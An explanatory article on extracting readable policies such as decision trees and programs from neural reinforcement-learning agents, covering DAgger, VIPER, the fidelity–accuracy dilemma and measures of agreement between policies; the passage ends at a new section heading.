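# Can a readable policy be trusted to match the neural policy it replaces?

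## What is a readable policy, and how is one extracted from a neural network?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to act by having it try actions in a game, a simulator or a machine. The program receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts itself to increase the total. The part that learns is now usually a neural network, which often performs very well but which nobody can read. In policy extraction, one response to this problem, researchers record what the trained network does in many situations, then use those records to fit something a person can follow, such as a decision tree, a handful of rules, a formula or a few lines of code. How much can be learned about the network from the readable version depends a good deal on how the fitting works.

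### The running example: cart-pole

Much of this research uses the same toy problem. A controller has to keep a pole hinged on top of a cart from falling over, and its only two actions are to push the cart left or right along a track. Gymnasium, a widely used library of such practice tasks, includes a standard version. The state, meaning everything the controller knows at a given moment, consists of four numbers, which Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* lists as the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

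A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. One run from start to finish is an episode. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, an episode starts with each of the four numbers set randomly between −0.05 and 0.05, and ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or time runs out. The return is the total reward over the episode. Every step earns a reward of 1, so the return here equals the number of steps the pole stayed up. The older version of the task stops at 200 steps and the newer one at 500. The extraction papers below mostly use the older version, where a return of 200 is a perfect score.

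A policy decides what to do in each state, and it also determines which states come up. A good cart-pole controller spends its 200 steps with the pole almost vertical, while a bad one passes through a few dozen states, many of them steep tilts, before the episode ends. A policy's state distribution is how often each state occurs when that policy controls the system. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) writes this distribution as d_π, the probability of each state at a given step, averaged over all steps from 1 to T. Two policies that differ in only a few states can have quite different distributions, because a single different action may lead to states the other policy never reaches.

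### Why the network is hard to read

The owner of a neural network can print every number in it. *Agent Embeddings* (2018) describes a very small cart-pole network, with a single layer of 30 units between input and output. It has 212 weights: 4 × 30 connections from the inputs plus 30 offsets, and 30 × 2 connections to the two outputs plus 2 offsets. These numbers fit on one sheet of paper, and a person could compute the network's action from them by hand.

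That person would not get a reason that carries over to the next state. Each of the 30 units mixes all four inputs, and each output mixes all 30 units, so no single weight stands for "the pole is falling to the right". Networks with more layers are even harder to interpret. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020), which used a cart-pole network with 38,531 parameters, notes that it is usually hard to say what a unit does beyond the first or last few layers, because each layer recombines the outputs of the one before.

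### Forms a person can follow

The most common readable form of policy is a decision tree. Each internal node compares one feature of the state with a cutoff value, and each leaf holds an action (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, *MAVIPER*, 2022). The policy chooses an action by following the test results from the top node to a leaf. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains one tree that balances a pole on a cart. Its first tests split the track into three regions. In the left region, the tree pushes the cart right, unless the cart and pole are both moving left and the pole leans far left. In that case, it pushes left to keep the pole from falling. The rules for the right region mirror these, and in the middle the action depends on the pole and the cart's speed.

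A small tree is also a set of rules, one for each path from top to leaf. (In a rule list the rules have an order, and the first one that applies decides.) *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) took a tree of size 7 from a cart-pole policy and found that it boiled down to a single rule. Written as a program it looks like this:

```
if pole_velocity >= -0.286 and pole_angle >= -0.071:
    push right
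else:
    push left
```

That rule earned an estimated return of 152.3, lower than the larger trees from the same policy.

Formulas are the third form. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a linear policy for mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. From the car's position x and velocity v it computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

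- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

When x = −0.5, which is about where episodes start, and v = −0.02, which means the car is rolling left, the scores are about 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the policy pushes left. When v is +0.02 instead, the scores are about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. The formula pushes the car in the direction it is already rolling, and a reader can work that out with a pocket calculator.

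Some readable policies combine trees with formulas. In *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020) build trees with very few nodes but allow each node a nonlinear formula. One node for the mountain-car task tests whether |0.96 − 0.63/x² + 0.28/v − 0.22xv| is at most 0.36, where x and v are rescaled. This test is compact, but its readability is a matter of taste.

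So readability is a matter of degree, and it doesn't depend only on a policy's form. Kohler and colleagues distinguish the effort of working out one action from the effort of reading the whole policy. They translated every policy into plain step-by-step Python, then used running time as a proxy for the first and file size for the second. Trees ran faster than neural networks, but a network's file could be smaller than that of a tree with a similar number of parameters, because a deep tree has many branches that aren't used for any given decision. Neither proxy involves a human reader, but the distinction is useful because a tree can be easy to follow for one decision and still be too large to understand as a whole.

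### Plain imitation

The simplest way to extract a readable policy is to run the network for many episodes, record each state with the action the network took there, and fit a decision tree that predicts the action from the state. This is called behaviour cloning, the basic form of imitation learning.

The standard fitting method for trees, CART, is greedy. It tries every feature and every cutoff, picks the one test that best separates the "push left" states from the "push right" states, and then repeats this inside each branch. A common measure of separation is the Gini score, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each action in a branch. A branch with a single action scores 0, and a branch split evenly between two actions scores 0.5.

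Dahlin and colleagues did this for cart-pole. They ran their network for 750 episodes and balanced the records so that both actions appeared equally often, which left 148,452 state–action pairs. The smallest ordinary tree that reached an average return of 200 had 6 parameters, since they count one feature and one cutoff for each of its three tests. Trees of every depth they tried from 2 to 9 reached the maximum except, oddly, depth 3.

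Cart-pole tolerates mistakes, but on harder tasks plain imitation has a well-known weakness. The records cover the states the network visits, while the tree, once in control, must act in the states it reaches itself, which may differ. Ross and colleagues give an example from the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, where the teacher was a near-optimal planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. Its records therefore contained no case of Mario standing right up against an obstacle, and the student often stayed stuck once it got there. More records of the same kind did not help, because the teacher never produced the missing situation.

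### DAgger: let the student drive

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The first round is plain imitation. From the second round on, the student chooses the actions, and the algorithm records what the teacher would have done in every state the student reached. It adds these state-action pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new student on the combined dataset. After a number of rounds, the algorithm returns the student that did best on validation.

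Plain imitation looks for the policy π with the smallest average error over states drawn from d_π*, the state distribution of the teacher π*. The error that matters in use is the average over d_π, the student's own distribution. Nobody can compute d_π in advance, because it depends on the policy being sought. DAgger approximates it by sampling. Each round adds states from the latest student's distribution to the training data, which over time comes to include the situations that such students tend to meet.

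The difference in practice can be large. Ross and colleagues counted falls per lap in a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, with a human player as the teacher. The student trained by plain imitation did not improve with more data, since most of the demonstration laps looked alike and did not show how to recover. The student trained with DAgger had stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. Letting the student play causes a problem early on, when it is still bad. In the *Mario* experiment, the first students filled the data with near-identical scenes of Mario stuck in one place. Letting the teacher take some of the turns in the early rounds helped slightly (an average distance of 3,030 per stage against 2,980).

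DAgger suits policy extraction well because the teacher is a neural network, which can label a million states overnight, while a human teacher would find the work tedious. In a larger comparison of roughly 40,000 imitation policies across control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games, Kohler and colleagues found plain imitation less efficient than DAgger wherever they tested both. The students nearly always matched their teacher's return on simple control tasks, but the average student fell short of it on the robots and the Atari games.

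### VIPER: spend the tree where mistakes are expensive

DAgger treats every wrong label as equally bad. This does little harm when the student is large, but a small tree has too few tests to label every state correctly, so it matters which states it gets wrong.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use an extra piece of information that many trained networks supply. Write Q(s, a) for the return still to come if the controller takes action a in state s and the network decides everything afterwards, and V(s) for the return still to come if the network decides from the start. The weight of a state is then

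weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a),

that is, what the worst possible action would cost. Take cart-pole with 100 steps left (the numbers here are only for illustration). With the pole nearly upright, either push is fine, both Q-values are about 100, and the weight is about 0. With the pole at 11 degrees and falling to the right, a push to the right saves it and keeps the 100, while a push to the left ends the episode at once and leaves about 1. That state weighs 99. Bastani and colleagues call a state critical when failing to take the network's action there forfeits all the later reward.

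Their algorithm, VIPER, is DAgger's loop with a resampling step based on this weight:

1. Start with an empty dataset, and put the network in charge.
2. Run whichever policy is in charge for M episodes and record every state it visits.
3. Label each recorded state with the network's action there, and add the pairs to the dataset.
4. Draw a new training set from the whole dataset, choosing each pair with probability proportional to its state's weight.
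5. Fit a decision tree to the drawn set with CART, and put that tree in charge.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are N trees, and return the one that does best on validation.

For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used M = 10 and N = 80, and represented the state as 7 numbers about the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. VIPER needed 769 nodes to reach the perfect score of 21, while DAgger, which doesn't use the weights, needed 7,967. To reach a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. Bastani and colleagues think VIPER's trees are smaller because it gets the critical states right first, which seems plausible. That explanation also implies that VIPER keeps its trees small partly by tolerating disagreement with the network where it has little effect on reward.

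DAgger's theoretical guarantees assume a kind of loss function that decision trees do not have, so VIPER uses DAgger's loop as a heuristic. Some networks also produce action probabilities but no Q-values. For those, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability for Q. The weight then reflects how strongly the network prefers one action over another, which may not match how much the choice matters. Kohler and colleagues left such networks out of their VIPER-style runs because they lack a Q-function. The cart-pole network in the next result produced only action probabilities.

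VIPER also doesn't guarantee a small tree. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, it extracted a tree with 9,757 nodes that achieved a return of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. Each of the tree's decisions is easy to trace, but the tree is too large to read in full.

### One test and two leaves

In Bastani and colleagues' cart-pole experiment, the controller had to keep the pole up while moving the cart to the right. The teacher, a network with one hidden layer, averaged the maximum return of 200.0 over 100 episodes. They extracted decision trees of various sizes and plotted the return of each. A tree with three nodes, one test and two leaves, was enough to reach 200.

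The tree's whole policy is to check one of the four numbers and push one way if it is below a cutoff, and the other way otherwise. It ignores the other three numbers. If two states have the same value for the tested number but the network pushes in opposite directions in them, the tree must get one of them wrong, because it pushes the same way in both. The tree could match the network everywhere only if the network also chose its pushes using a single input, and its training did not require this.

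The equal scores do not show that this happened. Cart-pole's return has a ceiling, and every policy that keeps the pole up for 200 steps gets 200, whether it holds the pole still or lets it wobble between 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right. The scores show only that neither the network nor the tree drops the pole from the usual starting positions within the time limit. Many other policies also manage this. For example, Dahlin and colleagues' six-parameter tree, which has three tests instead of one, also scores 200 on its version of the task.

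In the mountain car task, one of Dhebar and colleagues' readable policies chose a different action from the network in about 8.1% of states, yet it still got the car up the hill in 99.8% of episodes. They argue that the rules also explain how the network works, because they fitted the rules to the network's own data. Dahlin and colleagues are more careful, writing that a student's performance does not by itself indicate how far it matches or explains the network. The three-node tree suggests that Dahlin and colleagues are right. A good return is a good reason to use the tree, but someone who keeps the network running and reads the tree to learn about it needs evidence that the two agree, which the return does not provide.

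### Programs that copy nobody

Now that large language models are good at writing code, they are another source of readable policies, one that is easy to confuse with extraction. In *Program Distillation* (November 2026), Zheng, Ren and He give a language model a task description and a crude starting program. The model rewrites the program, receives the results of running it on the task, and revises it again. A new version replaces the old one only if it is valid code and scores higher on a fixed set of development episodes. The program may not use pretrained weights, external modules or lookup tables keyed to the random seeds.

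Across 27 control tasks, including cart-pole and mountain car, the best language model's programs averaged 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.204 for the starting programs and 0.656 for neural networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each network had one training run of at most a million steps, so longer or repeated training might narrow the gap. On average, the first successful revision of a program accounted for 68.7% of a run's total gain.

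"Distillation" normally means fitting a student to a teacher's outputs, but Zheng and colleagues say their method does not do this. The teacher here supplies ideas about how to balance a pole rather than a policy for the program to match. They did once let a language model play cart-pole directly, choosing every push. It kept the pole up for all 500 steps, but waiting for its answers took more than nine hours. The search for programs, however, rewards a high score, not making the same pushes as that model or any other.

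An extracted policy always raises the question of how closely it matches the original, whereas a policy invented to score well has no original to match. Some methods fall in between. Dhebar and colleagues first fit a tree to the network's actions, then cut it down to its top few nodes and retune the coefficients for return alone. The retuning doesn't require the tree to match the network, so the better the tree gets at the task, the less safe it is to assume that it still describes the network.

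## Is the readable policy meant to replace the network or to explain it?

Researchers who extracted rules from neural networks encountered this conflict between performance and description decades ago. Their networks were classifiers, which sort examples into categories. The conflict is easiest to see in that work because every example had a correct answer.

### Copy the error or correct it

In the early 2000s, researchers usually judged extracted rules by four qualities: fidelity, accuracy, consistency (whether repeated training gives rules with the same answers) and comprehensibility. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out that the first two can conflict. Write N(x) for the network's answer on example x, R(x) for the rules' answer and h(x) for the correct one. Over a set of test examples,

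fidelity = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

The fidelity–accuracy dilemma arises when the network gets a test example wrong. The rules lose accuracy if they repeat the network's answer and lose fidelity if they give the correct one.

Suppose a network answers yes or no on 100 examples and gets 90 right. Rules that copy every answer have 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. Rules that correct all ten errors have 90% fidelity and 100% accuracy, and rules that correct only four have 96% fidelity and 94% accuracy. On the ten examples the network gets wrong, raising one measure lowers the other. On the other 90, fixing a mistake in the rules raises both. Crude rules can therefore improve on both measures for a while, which may be why the conflict is easy to overlook.

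An algorithm from Zhou's group gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy with one setting and the reverse with another, and the four-part checklist gave no reason to prefer either. Zhou argued that the choice depends on the purpose. If people want an accurate classifier they can read, the network is just a tool for getting one, and they should drop fidelity from the checklist. If they want to understand the trained network, they should drop accuracy, because rules that are more accurate than the network cannot show how it works and are therefore undesirable.

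### What changes when the network acts

Bewley (2020) applied the argument to policies in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*. People can deploy the readable policy as a replacement and retire the network, or they can keep the network deployed and read or verify the readable policy to learn about the network.

There is no list of correct actions to check a policy against. When the cart-pole is nearly upright, pushing either way works, so a tree that disagrees with the network there is neither correcting an error nor making one. Bewley's nearest equivalent to accuracy is the return the readable policy earns when it is in control. As with the three-node cart-pole tree, earning the same return as the network does not establish that a policy behaves the same way, so return is an even weaker guide to fidelity than accuracy.

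A readable policy that replaces the network should be judged on its own return and safety. Bewley thinks researchers who want a replacement should have no interest in fidelity for its own sake. *SPOT* (2025), which describes a method for optimising decision-tree policies, similarly argues that the best readable policy may behave differently from the best network, so imitating the network can be counterproductive.

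A readable policy meant to explain a network should match it, faults included, so it is a problem if the readable policy performs better. For example, a cart-pole network might have one fault, which is that it keeps pushing right when the cart is near the right end of the track and still rolling right, so the cart runs off. A small tree fitted to the network's actions has too few tests to separate out this rare case, so it pushes left there and keeps the cart on the track. An engineer reads the tree, sees a sensible rule for the right-hand end and approves the network, which still has the fault. If the engineer had deployed the tree instead, the same difference would have been an improvement. Extracted trees do sometimes outscore their networks, as *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports for the Atari game *Road Runner*.

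### Rudin's case for replacement

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that when decisions have serious consequences, people should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it, so an explanation used alongside an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a reader who cannot tell which 10% cannot trust the explanation or, therefore, the model.

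Rudin also warns that an explanation can match a model's outputs while relying on different inputs, and that anyone who keeps both has two models to troubleshoot instead of one. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Its formula is secret and takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin compares it with a list of three rules that a learning algorithm found. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

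- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three priors

The two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin suggests a legal rule against deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good readable one exists.

An extracted tree that replaces the network avoids Rudin's main objection, because the rules people read are the rules that determine the actions. The objection to explanations is less decisive than it sounds, since an explanation that is wrong somewhere can still be right in the region a reader cares about, provided someone has checked that region. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) gives Rudin a similar reply, arguing that explanations of individual decisions can still be informative and that researchers should test them and set out their limits instead of giving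 them up. Critics have good reason to insist on this testing. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), which also sides with explanation, cites a study in which explanation methods gave reassuring results even for untrained models.

Sometimes the network can't be replaced. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that people can only explain an old or inaccessible system after the fact.

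### Are good readable policies available?

Rudin's proposal requires a readable model that is as good as the opaque one. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data with meaningful columns such as age or number of arrests. In a project on New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from reading the models and fixing the data. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the question as contentious. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a readable model scored slightly lower than the opaque one, 0.900 compared with 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

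Policies have been a harder case. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote that they knew of no general method for deep reinforcement learning that performed well and let people see what the agent was doing. In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) proved that every maze with k box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions has an optimal decision-tree policy of depth O(log k + 2^d). In a two-dimensional maze, the tree finds the agent's cell in a grid whose lines run along the obstacles' edges, then picks the best corner of that cell to head for. A shallow tree can still be too large to read. With 100 obstacles, about 16 tests are enough to find the cell, but the grid can have some 40,000 cells. Mansour and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody had found good readable policies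 for Go, chess or Atari games, or knew whether they exist.

Kohler and colleagues found no readable policy that could solve the Atari game *Seaquest*, whose state has 180 numbers even after software reduces the screen to a list of objects. In *Pong*, whose state has 20 numbers, simpler policies did better than complex ones. In a lunar-landing task, a small neural network had the best balance of return and readability.

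Programs written by language models have since narrowed the gap. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a Python controller for each of six Atari games and revised it after every episode. Judged by the best episode in each run, the programs beat PPO networks trained for 20 million steps on *Space Invaders*, *Asterix* and *Fishing Derby*, but lost to them on *Pong*, *Breakout* and *Freeway*. The revisions are easy to read. One *Pong* program steered the paddle towards the ball's current height, and the paddle kept arriving late. The next version aimed for the height the ball would reach five ticks later and allowed a smaller margin of error, and the score rose from −8 to +18. Separate software had already located the ball and paddles, so the readable program doesn't cover perception.

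Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, got similar results on other tasks. Their programs matched or beat the best standard algorithm in 15 of 19 environments, but fell short on simulated robots that need exact forces at each joint. Some of the programs run a full planning algorithm at every step, so a person could not easily work out an action by hand, even though the code is short.

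Readable rules also run in production. Google DeepMind (2025) says that AlphaEvolve, its system for improving programs with language models, found a rule that had helped schedule work across Google's data centres for over a year and recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.

The argument that readable policies are unavailable is weaker than it was in 2021, though it still holds for some tasks. Some users may also accept a lower return in exchange for a readable policy. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, say that neural networks are typically not an option where an application requires verification and accountability. None of this helps someone who has to keep using a particular network and wants to understand it.

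### Is there a coherent halfway point?

Bewley, following Zhou, says there is none: either people want to replace the network and should optimise for return, or they want to understand it and should optimise for fidelity. This seems too strong. Suppose a network steers a warehouse robot, and the staff have learned which aisles it uses and where it stops. A readable replacement might earn a higher return by taking other aisles, and start running into people. The reward says nothing about the staff's habits. What the warehouse needs is the policy with the highest return among those that act as the network does in a list of states K, the ones other people or systems depend on:

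maximise return(π), subject to π(s) = N(s) for every state s in K

A replacement can coherently need some fidelity. In the earlier example with 100 answers, suppose that other software relies on three of the network's ten errors. The right rules copy those three and correct the other seven, for a fidelity of 93% and an accuracy of 97%. Rules that copied three of the other errors instead would get the same two scores but break the other software. Because the averages are the same in both cases, someone has to write down K and check it.

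Bewley could answer that the reward should include a penalty for disrupting the staff, which would turn this back into ordinary replacement. That works in principle, but listing the behaviours to keep is often easier than deciding how much reward each should earn. Bewley also accepts the goal of matching the network's overall return, which fits neither side neatly. Someone building a practice opponent for a game might want this, since the opponent should be as strong as the original but need not make the same moves.

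Agreement can also be a means to a good return. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, fit a linear policy to an expert policy with an objective that rewards both. They start from a lower bound on how the two returns compare:

return(readable) − return(expert) ≥ A − γ/(2(1 − γ)³) · D²

Here A is the average advantage of the readable policy's actions, or how much better or worse they are than the expert's choices. D is the difference between the two policies' action probabilities, summed over actions, in the state where it is largest. The discount factor γ is below 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Raising A and lowering D both improve the guarantee, so combining them makes sense for a replacement. But the guarantee is weak. With γ = 0.99, the number multiplying D² is 495,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the guarantee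 rules nothing out unless D is below about 0.014.

Wherever the network is wrong, someone has to choose between copying the error and correcting it, and this part of Bewley's claim still holds. Optimizing a weighted average of fidelity to the network and return leaves that choice to the fitting algorithm.

### Fitting for one purpose and concluding for the other

Dispoto and colleagues then apply their method to a trading program that can buy or short-sell an asset. This expert was built from boosted decision trees rather than a neural network, but the problem is the same. The linear policy they extract is roughly "buy if the best bid is for more units than the best offer, and sell if it is for fewer". It makes a profit, and they conclude that "the agent learned" this rule. But they read the rule from the linear policy's coefficients, and their own analysis of the expert found that most of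 its many inputs mattered a good deal. Perhaps the linear policy captured what was essential in the expert, or perhaps it found a simpler rule that also makes money. Profit can't show which is true, but comparing the two policies' trades at the same moments could.

Bewley finds that earlier work also mixes the aims of replacing a network and explaining it. Coppens and colleagues fitted a tree to match a network that played a *Mario* game, then scored the tree by its reward, which levelled off about 30% below the network's. The shortfall makes the tree a poor replacement, but it doesn't show how well the tree describes the network. Bewley also objects that Bastani and colleagues proved properties of a tree and then attributed those properties to the network.

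Bewley draws one example from an earlier study, also by Bewley, that fitted trees of different sizes to car-driving policies. The largest trees matched more than 99.9% of the policies' actions on unseen test data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. A medium-sized tree is therefore the better choice for driving the car, while one of the largest is better for predicting what the original policy will do, if the user can still read it.

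A single tree can both replace a network and explain it. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) converts a network that schedules jobs on a computer cluster into a tree that is easier to deploy, then uses the tree to help design the network's reward. Deploying the tree is justified if it has scheduled jobs well, but using it to help design the reward requires evidence that the tree and the network respond to jobs in the same way.

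### What each use has to show

If the readable policy is meant to replace the network, the evidence has to come from episodes in which the readable policy is in control. These episodes should cover the conditions it will meet in use, including rare and dangerous starting points, because a policy with a good average return can still fail disastrously on occasion. The network's return is a useful benchmark, but the network's actions matter only in the states on a list like K. If the network is being replaced so that people can inspect the controller, the new policy also has to be small enough to inspect. Ringer and Tokic note that extracted trees are often too large, and they prune them for that reason.

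If the readable policy is meant to explain the network, the evidence has to compare the two policies' actions in the same states. These should include the states the network reaches in use and those the reader is asking about, and the results should show where and how often the policies disagree. The network's failures are an especially good test. An engineer can collect the episodes in which the network dropped the pole, go back to the last few states before each fall, and check which way the tree would have pushed. If the tree would have saved the pole, the engineer can't learn from it why the pole fell.

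## How is agreement between two policies measured?

Comparing two policies' actions in the same states requires choosing which states to use, how to score a mismatch and how to combine the scores. Researchers make these choices differently, and the same two policies can look nearly identical under one measure and unrelated under another.

### Action agreement

The most common measure is action agreement, the share of tested states in which the readable policy's action R(s) equals the network's action N(s). It is Zhou's fidelity, computed over states instead of examples.

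*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits one decision tree to each agent in a team, then calculates the share of decisions on which the trees and the neural policies agree, using 20,000 recorded decisions that were not used to fit the trees.

Action agreement is easy to calculate and explain. But it counts a harmless mismatch the same as a disastrous one, and it doesn't measure how close the network came to choosing another action. It can also be high for a policy that has learned almost nothing.

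### When one action dominates

A network that plays *Pong* might keep its paddle still in 900 of 1,000 test states, move it up in 50 and move it down in 50. A policy that never moves the paddle would agree with this network in 90% of these states, though it contains no information about when the network moves.

A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) writes as

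κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two policies would match if each kept its own mix of actions but chose them regardless of the state. For the policy that never moves, chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the same as the observed agreement, so κ is 0.

A tree that uses the three actions as often as the network does could match it in 850 of the 900 "stay" states, 25 of the 50 "up" states and 25 of the 50 "down" states. Its agreement would also be 90%, but chance agreement would be 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815, so κ would be about 0.46. Balanced accuracy, which averages the agreement within each of the network's actions, also separates the two policies, with 33% for the motionless policy and 65% for the tree.

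Correcting for chance agreement can reverse the ranking of two groups of cases by agreement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automatic classifiers that judged language models' reasoning. The classifiers agreed on 82.3% of one group of cases and 80.8% of another, but κ was lower for the first group (0.35) than for the second (0.42).

Lopsided action counts also occur in realistic control problems. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), the network used 149 of its 219 available actions in the recorded states, but it chose one about 2,700 times and another about 1,540 times, far more than the rest. The paper reasonably suggests that this concentration helps explain why a small tree can do well. The concentration also makes raw agreement hard to interpret without the action counts.

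Correcting for chance agreement doesn't help when a network always takes the same action. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, trained networks on two Atari games with three standard algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C). One A2C network took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states of *Ms. Pac-Man*, and another did so in all 278,159 states of *Road Runner*. The tree fitted to each network is a single leaf that agrees with it perfectly. Observed and chance agreement are both 1, so κ is 0 divided by 0, and Qian and colleagues rightly say that these runs carry no information. κ is also unreliable when a network almost always takes the same action, because it is then a ratio of two tiny numbers. In a similar case, *Making two action heads agree* (2026) plots the numerator against its largest possible value instead of reporting the ratio alone.

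### Probabilities and continuous actions

Many networks produce a probability for each action. Suppose a cart-pole network pushes left with probability 0.51 in some state. In the same state, one readable policy pushes left with probability 0.49 and another with probability 0.99. If we compare only each policy's most likely action, the second readable policy agrees with the network and the first does not, even though the first policy's probabilities are almost the same as the network's.

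A distance between the probabilities avoids this. When Dispoto and colleagues fit a readable policy, they use the squared distance, summed over states and actions:

Σₛ Σₐ (R(a|s) − N(a|s))²

Here R(a|s) and N(a|s) are the probabilities that the two policies give to action a in state s. In the example, the first policy's distance is 0.0008 and the second's is 0.46. Another option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *The Distillation Game* (2026) uses to keep one language model close to another. Its average over states is

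average over s of Σₐ R(a|s) · ln( R(a|s) / N(a|s) )

This gives about 0.0008 and 0.62. In this direction, the divergence is large when the readable policy favours actions that the network rarely takes. If R and N are swapped, the divergence is infinite for a tree that always outputs one action wherever the network gives any other action a nonzero probability, so a reported KL figure means little unless its direction is stated.

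A network that draws its actions at random can choose different actions in the same state. If it pushes left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time, two independent draws match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A tree that always pushes left matches a draw 80% of the time, which is the most any policy with a fixed action can achieve. The remaining 20% is due to the network's randomness rather than an error in the tree. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026), which trains a student to imitate an agent built on a language model, therefore reruns the agent on the same information and divides the student's balanced accuracy by the rate at which the agent reproduces its own decisions. A ratio of this kind can exceed 1. If plain agreement replaced balanced accuracy, the ratio for the tree would be 80/68, which is above 1 because the tree has no randomness, not because it is more faithful.

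When actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, two policies rarely choose exactly the same one. *ORCAID* (2026) reports the mean squared error, which is the average of (R(s) − N(s))² over test states, alongside the ratio of the two policies' rewards. Very different faults can produce the same mean squared error. A policy that is off by 0.1 in every state has an error of 0.01, and so does one that is off by 1 in a single state out of 100 and exact in the rest. The first might make a cart drift slowly to one side, while the second might shove it at a critical moment.

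### A corridor with one turn that matters

Bastani and colleagues use a small artificial problem to show how much agreement and reward can diverge. In a version with specific numbers, a corridor has 19 squares, numbered from −9 on the left to 9 on the right. The controller starts on square 0 and has 30 steps. Moving down from square −8 leads to a room worth 30 points. Square 9 is worth 29.5 points, and square −9 is a dead end worth nothing. An episode ends soon after the controller reaches any of these three places.

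The network walks left to square −8, moves down and collects 30. Compare it with two very simple readable policies:

- "Always left" visits ten squares and makes the network's choice on nine of them. It walks past the room and earns 0.
- "Always right" visits ten squares and makes the network's choice on only one, square 9, where right is the only move available. It earns 29.5.

The policy with 90% agreement loses the entire return, while the policy with 10% agreement loses half a point. If the corridor has 199 squares and the room is worth 300, the first policy has 99% agreement and a return of 0, while the second has 1% agreement and a return of 299.5. Bastani and colleagues prove that as the corridor grows, the first policy's rate of disagreement shrinks towards zero but its loss per step does not, and that the reverse holds for the second policy.

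Their alternative is to score each action by what it costs. With the same V (the network's return from a state on) and Q (its return after a given first action) as in VIPER's weights, the cost of the readable policy's choice is

cost(s) = V(s) − Q(s, R(s))

For "always left", the loss is 0 at every step except the one at square −8, where it is 30. For "always right", the loss is 0 for the first eight steps, because the network could still turn round and reach the room in time. It is 0.5 for the last step, from square 8 to square 9. The totals, 30 and 0.5, are exactly the amounts of return the two policies lose. Bastani and colleagues prove that the total always equals the lost return on average, as long as the states come from the readable policy's own episodes and V and Q take account of the time left.

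Square −8 is what Bastani and colleagues call a critical state. Dispoto and colleagues give another example, from trading. Prices barely move most of the time, so buying or not buying makes little difference, but a few large price changes produce most of the profit. A readable policy can match the expert whenever prices are quiet and still miss the few trades that make most of the money.

VIPER chooses its training examples using a cruder weight than this loss, based on the worst action in a state rather than the action the readable policy takes. In Bastani and colleagues' corridor, trying a move that isn't available ends the episode, so moving down from an ordinary square also loses 30 in reward. Every square from −8 to 8 therefore has the same weight, and VIPER's resampling would not favor the one turn that matters. The weight works better in problems like cart-pole, where most states have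 no disastrous action.

Losing little reward is a good reason to deploy the policy "always right", but someone who read it to learn how the network behaves would expect the network to go to the wrong end of the corridor.

### Which states to test

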